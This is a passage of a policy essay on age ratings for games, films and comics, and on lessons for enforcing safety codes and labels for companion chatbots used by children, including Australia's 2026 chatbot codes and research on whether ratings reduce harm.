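PEGI has a complaints board for disputes about ratings and an enforcement committee for breaches of its code. In 2023 it fined two companies €5,000 each for failing to report paid random items: Activision Blizzard for *Diablo Immortal* and Plaion for an edition of *Hunt: Showdown*. *Diablo Immortal* earned $48.9 million in its first 30 days, and GamesIndustry.biz calculated that at that rate it made back the fine in under five minutes. The site suspected a careless mistake, since Activision Blizzard had apparently told the ESRB about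 the same feature. It proposed a fine of 1% of revenue, which would have been about $1 million for the game's first two months.

A company weighing the risks will compare what it gains by hiding something with the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose concealment would bring in €500,000 and PEGI detects half of such cases. The fine must then exceed €1 million to make concealment unprofitable. PEGI's range for a first serious breach was €5,000 to €20,000. At the same detection rate, even the maximum fine would make concealment unprofitable only if the gain were below €10,000. Other consequences, such as bad publicity or a dispute with a console maker, may deter publishers more.

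PEGI acknowledged in June 2026 that enforcement needed work. In a presentation that month, it listed a more visible process, "with sanctions at the very end", among its next steps and asked whether the system needed a legal basis.

CARA can delay a release by withholding a rating. In 2007 the film industry's trade association suspended the rating process for the horror film *Captivity* for about a month after the distributor put up billboards the association had rejected. This penalty works only while the distributor needs cinemas that insist on ratings.

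An app store can remove a chatbot overnight, which makes it the strongest private enforcer on phones. But the store may take up to 30% of an app's sales, so it also loses money when it removes a popular companion app.

### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried a code that had almost no penalties. Its main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check their reports, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

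In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme became cleaner. They used the government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. In their sample, 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and type.

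Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test could only detect an effect from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore found no sign that the code made members improve faster, but it is less certain that the code slowed them down.

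Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. The association could have cited that fall as proof that its code worked, although non-members were improving at least as fast. A chatbot code could likewise get credit for safety improvements that had other causes, such as lawsuits or better models.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which was backed by a government regulator. That body had twice passed its own assessment of a power company to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggested that penalties may need to come from "informed outsiders", and gave the film ratings board, CARA, as a possible example. But CARA depends on the industry's fees, so it is not fully an outsider.

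By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its original codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

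King and Lenox could do this research only because the law required factories to report their emissions. No comparable register exists for harmful chatbot conversations. A weak chatbot code might also attract the companies with the worst reputations, because they would have the most to gain from joining.

### Government action against false labels

The FTC's case against Take-Two shows how a government can support a private rating without writing or adopting it. A company that prints a rating on a box is making a claim to its customers, and the government can treat that claim as deceptive if the company left something out when it sought the rating. American courts have blocked states from turning private ratings into law, but punishing a deceptive claim does not raise the same problem.

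A chatbot company could face such a case if it advertised a "suitable for 13+" rating after hiding bad test results, or kept using the rating after replacing the tested model. The approach would not work against a company that made no claim about children. A slogan such as "designed with families in mind" would be much harder to prove false than a rating with published criteria. The FTC settlement came almost eleven months after the ESRB revoked the game's rating, and a chatbot company might replace its model several times in that period.

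### Ratings with legal force in Britain and Germany

Under the British law that backs PEGI's ratings, a shop commits an offence if it sells a boxed game rated 12, 16 or 18 to someone under that age. The maximum penalty includes six months in prison. The Games Rating Authority can also refuse to rate a game, which makes the boxed version illegal to sell. But stores use PEGI ratings voluntarily for downloads, so the law covers a shrinking part of the market.

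Germany's Youth Protection Act gives publishers a reason to apply for a rating, because shops may not sell an unlabelled game to anyone under 18. Germany also has a system for online content that lawyers call "regulated self-regulation". A company that belongs to a recognised self-regulatory body and follows its decisions gets some legal protection, because the state's media regulator can normally step in only when that body has clearly misjudged a case.

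British and German law mainly punishes sellers for breaking age limits on boxed games. A chatbot company usually supplies its product directly to the user, so a law that punished only shops would not cover it.

### Australia's codes for companion chatbots

Australia has gone furthest in applying an industry code to chatbots. Under its Online Safety Act, industry groups draft codes and submit them to the eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator. She decides whether to register them and can write binding standards herself if the drafts are inadequate. In April 2025 she told the industry that none of its latest drafts gave enough protection and set a final deadline of 20 May for better ones, according to eSafety. She registered three codes that June and six more in September. The September codes, which cover companion chatbots, took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital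 Duty of Care*.

The codes cover pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. An AI company must assess in writing how likely its service is to generate such material. According to Fraser and colleagues, a high-risk service must then check users' ages, while a medium-risk one can choose between age checks and safeguards that it tests regularly. Companies must also handle complaints, employ safety staff and report to eSafety each year. Companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental-health information.

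The rules also apply to sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must require their customers to follow Australian law, and must enforce that requirement. This partly closes the gap left by downloadable models.

A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). The regulator named chatbots as one of its first priorities under the codes. A week before the deadline, more than half of the AI services in one review had made no public commitment to meet it, according to a Reuters story cited in Sen's *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (2026).

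The first formal steps against companion companies used a different power. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four of them, including Character.AI and Chai, demanding information about how they protected children. MinterEllison's *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* notes that a company could be penalised for failing to answer. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* reports that Character.AI replied with a list of changes it had made or planned, including age checks, limits on open-ended chat and a tool to analyse the sentiment of conversations. The company had other reasons for the changes, including American lawsuits, so the notices may not have caused them. By early December 2026 there was no report of a penalty against a companion chatbot under the codes.

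#### Objections, and a broader law

Fraser and colleagues consider the Australian approach the most balanced of those they compared, although one of the researchers has an honorary advisory role with eSafety. They criticise the code for focusing on harmful content and doing little about unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. They also warn that working closely with the industry could make the regulator too sympathetic to it, and that companies may complete the paperwork without making their products safer. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, acknowledged part of this problem in November 2026, when she argued that company assurances were not enough and that regulators must be able to examine the systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

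The codes did not prevent legislation. Less than nine months after the chatbot rules took effect, on 25 November 2026, parliament passed a stronger law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It requires online services, including chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harms, with a maximum penalty of 5% of a company's global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). An amendment extends the law to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*), but children may still use chatbots. Australians will also be able to sue for damages, and the main duty starts a year after the law receives assent (Faisal, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*, 2026).

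The US ambassador objected that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The complaint about vagueness is stronger for emotional dependence than for pornography, because a company can recognise an explicit picture more easily than it can tell when a chatbot has begun to replace a user's friends. Regulators could reduce this vagueness by publishing examples and test criteria.

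### What a sanction for chatbots would need

A rating body for chatbots would first need something valuable to withdraw. It could license its label by contract and end the licence if a company hid a known risk. The film industry's dispute with Meta showed that the owner of a rating can use trademark law to control how others use the rating's name. But losing a label will matter only if app stores, schools or model suppliers require one, as shops did for games. Fines should also rise with revenue. Even so, they may have little effect on a company close to bankruptcy, as Character.AI was, so the body would need the power to suspend a rating immediately.

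Enforcing the code would also require evidence. Anyone with a copy of *San Andreas* could check what was on the disc, but a chatbot conversation is stored on the company's servers, and the model that produced it may be gone within weeks. The contract should require companies to keep a record of each version, its instructions and its test results. After a serious complaint, investigators should be able to see the relevant logs, with the child's or family's consent where possible. Anonymous test accounts, which the original examination needs anyway, would also help. Australia's new law covers data access and "sock puppet identities" (fake accounts), according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

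Many failures will become known only if companies report them, and a strict penalty for every failure would give staff a reason not to look for problems. The ESRB's deadline of January 2006 suggests a better arrangement. A company that reports a fault promptly would have to fix it and perhaps accept a higher age rating, while one that conceals a fault would also pay a fine. The body would need to define a reportable incident and set a time limit, or companies could claim that they were still investigating.

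The body that enforces the code must be able to punish the company that pays it most. If one AI company contributed $4 million of the body's $10 million budget, expelling that company would cost the body 40% of its income. A compulsory levy on all chatbot companies would remove this problem, and collecting fees several years in advance would reduce it. The people who decide on penalties should not work for members, and they should publish their decisions so that others can see whether large companies get easier treatment.

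The ESRB acted against the publisher of the best-selling game of 2004, so a body that depends on industry fees can sometimes be firm. But the scene was already public, and the House of Representatives called for an FTC investigation the same month. Only the company and one family may know about a chatbot failure. The rating body would then need a regulator it could give the evidence to, and the family would need a way to complain directly to that regulator if the rating body did nothing.

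## Whether families used the ratings and children came to less harm

A shop that refuses to sell a Mature-rated game to a 13-year-old will still sell it to his mother. The ratings therefore depend on parents, who have to know what a label means, agree with it and act on it at home.

### What parents say they do

The evidence about parents comes mostly from surveys, and the industry paid for most of them. In 2023 PEGI added questions to GameTrack, a survey that the polling firm Ipsos runs for the publishers' European trade body. In June 2026 PEGI presented newer answers from 5,114 parents whose children play games. The ESRB commissions its own survey every year. *Ratings Awareness and Use Among Parents Remain High* (Jay, 2019) and *No News is Good News When It Comes to Appropriate Video Games* (Vance, 2025) report some of the results. In 2007 the FTC used public money to ask American parents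 similar questions.

| Survey | Who paid | Knew the ratings | Said they used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGI, 2023 | Games industry | 79% | 76% |
| PEGI, presented in 2026 | Games industry | 79% | 75% |
| ESRB, 2019 (Jay) | ESRB | 87% | 77% |
| ESRB, 2025 (Vance) | ESRB | 83% | 77% |
| FTC, 2007 | US government | 87% | about 70% |

The FTC's results resemble the industry's, so the sponsors probably did not distort the numbers much. But the survey criteria were easy to satisfy. PEGI counted anyone who had ever used its labels when buying a game for a child, and the ESRB counted parents who said they checked the rating every time or most of the time.

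In PEGI's newer survey, 50% of the parents who knew the labels said they always followed them, 25% used them but did not always follow them, 17% did not use them when buying games, and 8% did not know. PEGI put this question only to the 79% of parents who knew the labels, so about 40% of all the parents in the survey claimed always to follow them. *All about Video Games* (2026), a report by Video Games Europe, the trade body that pays for GameTrack, states that 75% of parents use the labels, but among all parents whose children play, the share is nearer 59%. Both the 40% and the 59% would be a few points higher if PEGI's printed total of 4,348 parents who knew the labels is correct, since that is 85% of the sample.

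Children's answers suggest that many parents are less strict than they claim, or less successful at enforcing their rules. In a study that the ESRB commissioned, 60% of parents said they never let their children play Mature-rated games. In 2004, with a grant from the US Justice Department, Cheryl Olson and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital asked 1,254 pupils aged 12 to 14 which games they had played a lot in the past six months. Nearly half of all the pupils and 68% of the boys named at least one Mature-rated game.

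In 2004, shops still sold games rated for ages 17 and over to most of the teenagers the US Federal Trade Commission sent to buy them. By the time the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, surveyed 2,002 Americans aged 8 to 18 in 2008 and 2009, shops were refusing four in five of the commission's young shoppers. Even so, 56% of the children surveyed had played *Grand Theft Auto* at some time. Some were old enough for the game, and others may have tried it once at a friend's house, so the figure does not measure how many parents ignored the rating. It does show that shops' refusal rates can be a poor guide to what children play.

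Parents may also disagree with the label or find that it omits what they care about. *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2018) found that parents thought PG-13 films with gun violence were more suitable for children older than 13, even when they saw the shooting as justified. *Alcohol and Tobacco Content in UK Video Games* reports that alcohol and tobacco appeared in all five games that young people in its survey played most, but PEGI's labels did not mention either.

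In PEGI's newer survey, 52% of parents wanted the final say on what and how their children play, and 23% would accept an outside body's decision if they could override it. Only 11% would accept a decision they could not override. Among parents with a child aged 13 to 17, 25% did not regulate online contact in games at all, compared with 6% of those with a child aged 6 to 12. The chatbot lawsuits also concern teenagers more than any other group.

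According to Vance, parents most often said they judged a game by playing it (54%), with the ESRB's rating a close second. Parents learn much less from trying out a chatbot, so they would have to rely on a label more than they do for games.

### Whether labels attract children

An age label may also make a product more tempting. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 2009, Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues at VU University Amsterdam gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 short descriptions of invented games, each with an age or violence label, and asked how much they wanted to play each one. According to HealthDay, children of all ages preferred games with restrictive age labels, and boys were especially keen on those with violence labels. Fox News' *Kids drawn to restricted video games* reported that the violence labels appealed most to children who tend to do the opposite of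 what they are told, which psychologists call reactance. The New Republic's *Violent Video Games and the Supreme Court's Ruling* cited the experiment to argue that the existing ratings were a poor deterrent.

The experiment made the label unusually important, because the children knew almost nothing else about each game. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, repeated the test with the covers of real but little-known games and DVDs. They showed 657 Dutch pupils ten covers each on a laptop, varying the labels at random but keeping them at their normal size and in their normal place. The pupils rated how attractive each product was, mostly by answering questions such as how eager they were to play it.

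Age labels made no difference to how appealing pupils found the products. On a ten-point scale, products averaged 6.00 without an age label, 6.02 with a label for which the pupil was old enough and 6.01 with one for which the pupil was too young. Pupils who strongly resisted restrictions and liked thrills did not respond to the labels either. Warnings about violence, sex and bad language slightly reduced the appeal for 9- to 11-year-olds, from 6.45 to 6.12. Gosselt and colleagues also noted that the only earlier experiment to use real covers, a 1992 study of music albums, had not found that labels made the albums more appealing.

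A smaller Belgian experiment found that labels had some appeal even on game covers. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, made up six covers and had 41 people choose between pairs of them. The 20 minors chose labelled covers more often than unlabelled ones, while the adults showed no such preference. This fits the idea that a label tempts only the people it restricts. But the sample was tiny, and the minors also liked violence warnings, which do not restrict anyone.

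Age ratings probably tempt children mainly when children have little other information. An app's store page has pictures and reviews, so a rating there should do little harm. A list of chatbot characters may give only a name and a line of description, which is closer to Bijvank's materials. An "R" beside a vampire boyfriend character could attract children, though nobody seems to have tested this. A platform could avoid the problem by hiding restricted characters from children's accounts.

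### Whether parents' rules make a difference

Children whose parents act on the ratings see less of the restricted material. Iowa State University (2017) summarised research by Russell Laczniak and colleagues, who found that children spent less time on violent games when their parents used the ESRB's ratings to guide purchases and set rules for play. Knowing the ratings was not enough, and Laczniak stressed that acting on them in this way "requires effort and time".

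A few studies follow children for longer. James Sargent and colleagues at Dartmouth surveyed about 2,600 American adolescents who had never smoked, and contacted them again one to two years later. By then, 2.9% of those whose parents never let them watch R-rated films had tried smoking, compared with 7.0% of those allowed such films once in a while and 14.3% of those allowed them more often. *Associations between media parenting practices and early adolescent consumption of R-rated movies* cites similar research in which limits on mature games predicted less fighting.

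These gaps are hard to interpret because strict parents differ from lenient ones in other ways. A father who enforces film ratings may also keep closer track of where his son goes at night. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, such as parents' smoking and children's school marks, but they cannot be sure they have measured everything that matters. The studies therefore support the rating as a tool for parents who already want to set limits, but are weaker evidence of what would happen if a label persuaded other parents to start.

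### Why a fall in harm is hard to show

Ratings might reduce harm by too little for a study to detect. Suppose 11% of children who play violent games get into a fight each year, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the games cause the whole difference. If every child would play without ratings, and ratings stop a fifth of them, the share who fight falls from 11% to 10.8%. A study would need about 380,000 children with ratings and the same number without to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

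Researchers could not compare children who had ratings with similar children who did not, because each system started across a whole country or continent at about the same time. They could only look at trends before and after. American arrests of under-18s for violent crime peaked in 1994, the year the ESRB opened, and had fallen by 78% by 2020. Policing, drug markets, the economy and other factors also affect crime, so the fall does not show that the ratings worked. Nor does it show that violent games, which sold in huge numbers over the same period, were harmless and needed no ratings.

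### The dispute over violent games

Whether the ratings prevented harm also depends on whether the games cause any. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they measure different things. In 2010 the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues combined studies with more than 130,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In 2015 Christopher Ferguson combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of about 0.06.

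If children are split into equal halves by how much violent gaming they do, and again by how aggressive they are, a correlation of 0.19 would put about 60% of the heavier players in the more aggressive half. A correlation of 0.06 would put 53% there, and no link would put 50% there. Ferguson's estimate is lower partly because he preferred results that adjusted for other influences, such as sex and family background. Boys play violent games more than girls do and get into more fights, so a comparison that ignores sex exaggerates the link.

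Many of the experiments also measure mild aggression, such as how loud a blast of noise a participant gives an opponent in a game, which can happen without any risk of an assault. A 2018 analysis by Anna Prescott, Sargent and Jay Hull is a larger problem for the sceptics. It covered 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time, and found that violent gaming predicted later physical aggression even after allowing for how aggressive they had been at the start. The standardised effect was about 0.11, and 0.08 with further adjustments.

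For *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein published their analysis plan in advance to reduce the error that can come from choosing among analyses after seeing the data. They interviewed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 about their recent games and used official European and American ratings to decide how violent each game was. Each teenager's carer separately assessed the teenager's aggression over the past month. The teenagers who played violent games were no more aggressive than the others.

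The British study's design is strong for testing whether violent games and aggression go together, but it measured both at one time and could have missed a delayed effect. Carers also don't see every fight. By contrast, *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* found a link in a survey of 166 players that also relied on PEGI's ratings. Its sample was much smaller, so the British result deserves more weight.

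The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that violent games have a small, reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but found too little evidence to blame the games for violence. *Video games and disability*, a review that gives both sides, cites research by DeCamp and Ferguson in which games were a weak predictor of violent behaviour compared with influences such as the home. If games do this little harm, a rating on the box can prevent only some of it. Ratings can still be useful to parents who object to gore for other reasons, such as nightmares or taste.

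### Violent films and crime on the same day

*Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), by the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna, compared American assault records from 1995 to 2004 with the audiences for violent films in cinemas. It measured the films' violence using scores from the website Kids-in-Mind. The films showing changed from one weekend to the next for reasons that had little to do with local crime, so the study could test their effect by comparing weekends when violent films drew large audiences with other weekends.

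For every extra million people who watched violent films, assaults fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between six in the evening and midnight, because people in a cinema could not be fighting elsewhere. The fall was larger from midnight to six in the morning, after the films had ended. Dahl and DellaVigna suggest that young men prone to violence had chosen the film over a night of drinking. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, and they found no rebound in assaults over the next three weeks.

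The study cannot rule out long-term effects on children, and its audiences included many adults. It still shows a weakness in the case for age limits, which usually rests on the assumption that less exposure means less harm. A 16-year-old who cannot get into an R-rated film will do something else that evening, and whether he is safer depends on what he does. The same applies to a teenager who loses access to a chatbot. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, users said companion chatbots comforted them and let them practise relationships, but also made them dependent. Some were distressed when an outage or a new model interrupted the relationship. An age limit could protect some of these users and hurt others, especially if a company imposed it suddenly.

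### Smoking in films

Researchers' most specific claim about what a rating could prevent concerns smoking. In *Influence of Motion Picture Rating on Adolescent Response to Movie Smoking*, Sargent, Susanne Tanski and Mike Stoolmiller (2012) followed 6,522 American adolescents for two years, with 4,575 remaining at the end. They counted the smoking scenes in 532 recent hit films and estimated how many each adolescent had seen, based on his or her viewing.

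For every 500 additional smoking scenes adolescents saw in PG-13 films, their risk of starting to smoke at any given time was 49% higher. For R-rated films it was 33% higher, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Sargent and colleagues took the similarity as evidence that the smoking itself mattered. They reasoned that R-rated films should have shown a stronger link if the cause were sex, violence or the sort of teenager who seeks out adult films. They calculated that removing nearly all smoking from PG-13 films would reduce adolescent smoking by 18%. They argued that an automatic R rating for smoking could achieve this because studios would cut smoking scenes to keep a PG-13 rating.

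Their data also contain some indirect evidence that the R rating limits exposure. The typical adolescent had seen about three times as much smoking in PG-13 films as in R-rated ones, even though most films with smoking are rated R. *Adult film ratings to stop kids lighting up* cites film industry figures showing that just over half of the 6,174 films rated between May 2007 and May 2015 contained smoking. Of those, 73% were rated R or NC-17 and 21% were rated PG-13. Teenagers may prefer PG-13 films, but the rating and their parents' rules probably explain some of the difference.

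The 18% estimate assumes that studios would remove the cigarettes rather than accept an R, which would lose them younger viewers. It also assumes that seeing smoking on screen causes people to smoke. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* tried to separate the effect of smoking scenes from that of other adult content, but adolescents who had seen a lot of one had almost always seen a lot of the other. *Effect of Exposure to Smoking in Movies on Young Adult Smoking* found that people in New Zealand who had seen more smoking in films were more likely to smoke, even allowing for friends and family. But it surveyed them only once, so people who already smoked might have been drawn to such films.

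Critics also question whether films exaggerate smoking. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking* cites an analysis of 447 popular films in which smoking was about as common as in real life (23.2% against 24.8%). But a 12-year-old could still copy smoking that is portrayed accurately.

In CARA's 2015 survey of 1,488 parents, 39% were very concerned about smoking in films, while 80% were very concerned about graphic sex. The tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz dismissed the industry's surveys as biased and pointed to one from Mississippi State University, in which 70% of adults wanted an R rating for most films that show smoking. The two results do not contradict each other, because the surveys asked different questions and only CARA's was limited to parents.

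CARA never gave films an automatic R for smoking, yet cigarette use among American high-school students fell from about 16% in 2011 to about 2% in 2023. Taxes, smoking bans and the rise of vaping are more likely reasons than anything CARA did. The fall shows that an automatic R was not essential to reducing teenage smoking, but it does not refute Sargent and colleagues, because smoking might have fallen faster with one.

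### What the Comics Code cost

The Comics Code had much clearer effects on publishers than on children. The number of American comics titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to about 250 in 1956. EC, whose horror and crime comics had been among the most admired in the business, was left with only *Mad*. *The Ten-Cent Plague* (Hajdu, 2008) lists more than 800 artists, writers and others who never worked in comics again after the purge of the 1950s.

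The code caused only part of this. Wholesalers and campaigners had turned against crime and horror comics before it took effect, and television was spreading quickly. EC's distributor also went bankrupt in 1956. But the code banned the genres that several publishers depended on, and kept them banned long after the campaign had died down. Adults lost those comics too, since the code had no category for older readers.

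There is no good evidence that the Comics Code reduced delinquency. Delinquency cases in American juvenile courts kept rising in the later 1950s, but this does not prove that the code failed, because growth in the number of teenagers and changes in policing could explain the rise. Nobody set up a comparison that could have shown whether the code worked, and Wertham's unreliable case histories gave no baseline measure of harm. A ban on content can therefore do large and visible harm without anyone measuring its benefit. A chatbot code that forbids all talk of suicide or sex carries a similar risk, since some teenagers have nowhere else to ask.

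### What researchers could measure with chatbots

Researchers on film and games argued about small average changes across millions of people, but families suing chatbot companies allege severe harm to a particular child, such as a death or breakdown, and can produce the messages in court. Harms this rare and severe can disappear in an average. If a chatbot slightly cheered up most lonely teenagers and drove one in 100,000 towards suicide, a survey like Przybylski and Weinstein's would probably show a benefit.

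Chatbot companies have much better records than cinemas had. Their logs show what the chatbot wrote, to which account and when, so investigators do not have to rely on a teenager's memory. Although a log can show that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, researchers need a comparison to find out what the child would have done without it.

Software companies often release a feature to some users before others, which would provide a comparison group. Suppose a company has 2 million teenage accounts and gives a new safeguard to a random half of them first. If about 0.15% of teenagers express suicidal intent in a week, the rate OpenAI estimated for its users, the company would expect about 1,500 such teenagers in the half without the safeguard. If the safeguard reduced that number by a tenth, the other half would have about 1,350. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

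Researchers could not tell from the log whether those 150 teenagers felt better or had taken their troubles to another app. Deaths are a more reliable measure but are far too rare. If 7 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, each group of a million would have about 70 deaths, and a fall to 63 could easily be chance. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take about 21 million teenagers in each group, so the two groups together would need roughly twice as many teenagers as there are Americans aged 13 to 17. Researchers would have to settle for measures between the log and deaths, such as emergency visits or regular surveys of sleep, friendships and mood, with the families' consent.

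It would also be unethical for a company to withhold a crisis referral that it knows is useful just to create a comparison group. Releasing a change to randomly chosen users is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it will help, as with a forced break after an hour, and when both groups keep the existing protections.

State chatbot laws could provide another comparison, because Washington's and Connecticut's take effect six months before Georgia's, Idaho's and Iowa's. Suppose harmful replies fell from 10 to 7 per 1,000 conversations in the first two states, and from 10 to 9 in states where no law had changed. The best estimate of the laws' effect would be the difference between the two falls, or 2 per 1,000. The comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest rules in every state, although children in the other states would then benefit too.

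Testing the effect of the label itself would be cheaper. Texas already requires app stores to ask parents before a child downloads an app. A store could include a new chatbot rating in that request for a random half of parents, then compare how many in each half approve. Within weeks, researchers would know whether the label changes parents' decisions. The film and game industries have mostly inferred this from polls of parents.

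### What parents and experts wanted from a label

One study, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), has asked parents directly about ratings for AI characters. It used real Character.AI conversations that 11 users aged 13 to 21 had donated. In the main study, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology each read excerpts from four conversations and discussed the risks. Five pilot interviews brought the total to 26.

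Some participants proposed rating each character PG, PG-13 or R, so that parents could block violent or sexual ones. A few wanted to copy the rating from the original film, so that a killer from an R-rated horror film would be off limits to younger users. The idea appeals because parents already know what the letters mean. Parents could reliably learn from a label who the character is meant to be, its intended age, and whether its creator intended romance. Yu and colleagues also report requests for a card describing a character's values and likely behaviour.

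A film's rating would be a poor guide to what a chatbot playing one of its characters says. Most of Darth Vader's films are rated PG, but the talking version in *Fortnite* was soon swearing. In the interviews, one participant described a character that claimed to be 14 but talked like an adult grooming a child, and others worried about friendly characters that suddenly became intimate. A rating based on the character's description would not have reflected either problem.

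Many of the participants' concerns also depended on the child. They wanted to know who had started the flirting, how many hours a day the child spent with the character, and whether the child had a history of trauma. Twelve thought romantic roleplay could be acceptable for some teenagers under the right conditions, while six would rule it out for everyone under 18. Several considered light flirting suitable at 12 or 13 but disagreed about when anything more intimate became acceptable.

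When judging the conversations, parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious remark as high risk, while experts looked for something that recurred or grew worse. A label could roughly address the parents' concern by stating that a character discusses suicide or flirts, but it could not warn of the pattern of dependence that worried experts, because that develops only after a parent has read the label. Detecting such a pattern would require monitoring, which the two groups also disagreed about. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying, but the experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis because they feared teenagers would otherwise stop confiding in anyone.

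These interviews show what people ask for, but there were too few to show how common each view is. All the participants lived in the United States and came from an online recruitment site, and nobody tested whether a label would have changed a parent's decision. Still, one of their requests would be simple to adopt. Parents said names such as "Level 1" and "Level 2" would mean little to them, and asked for five to ten concrete examples of what each level allows, such as flirting or holding hands.
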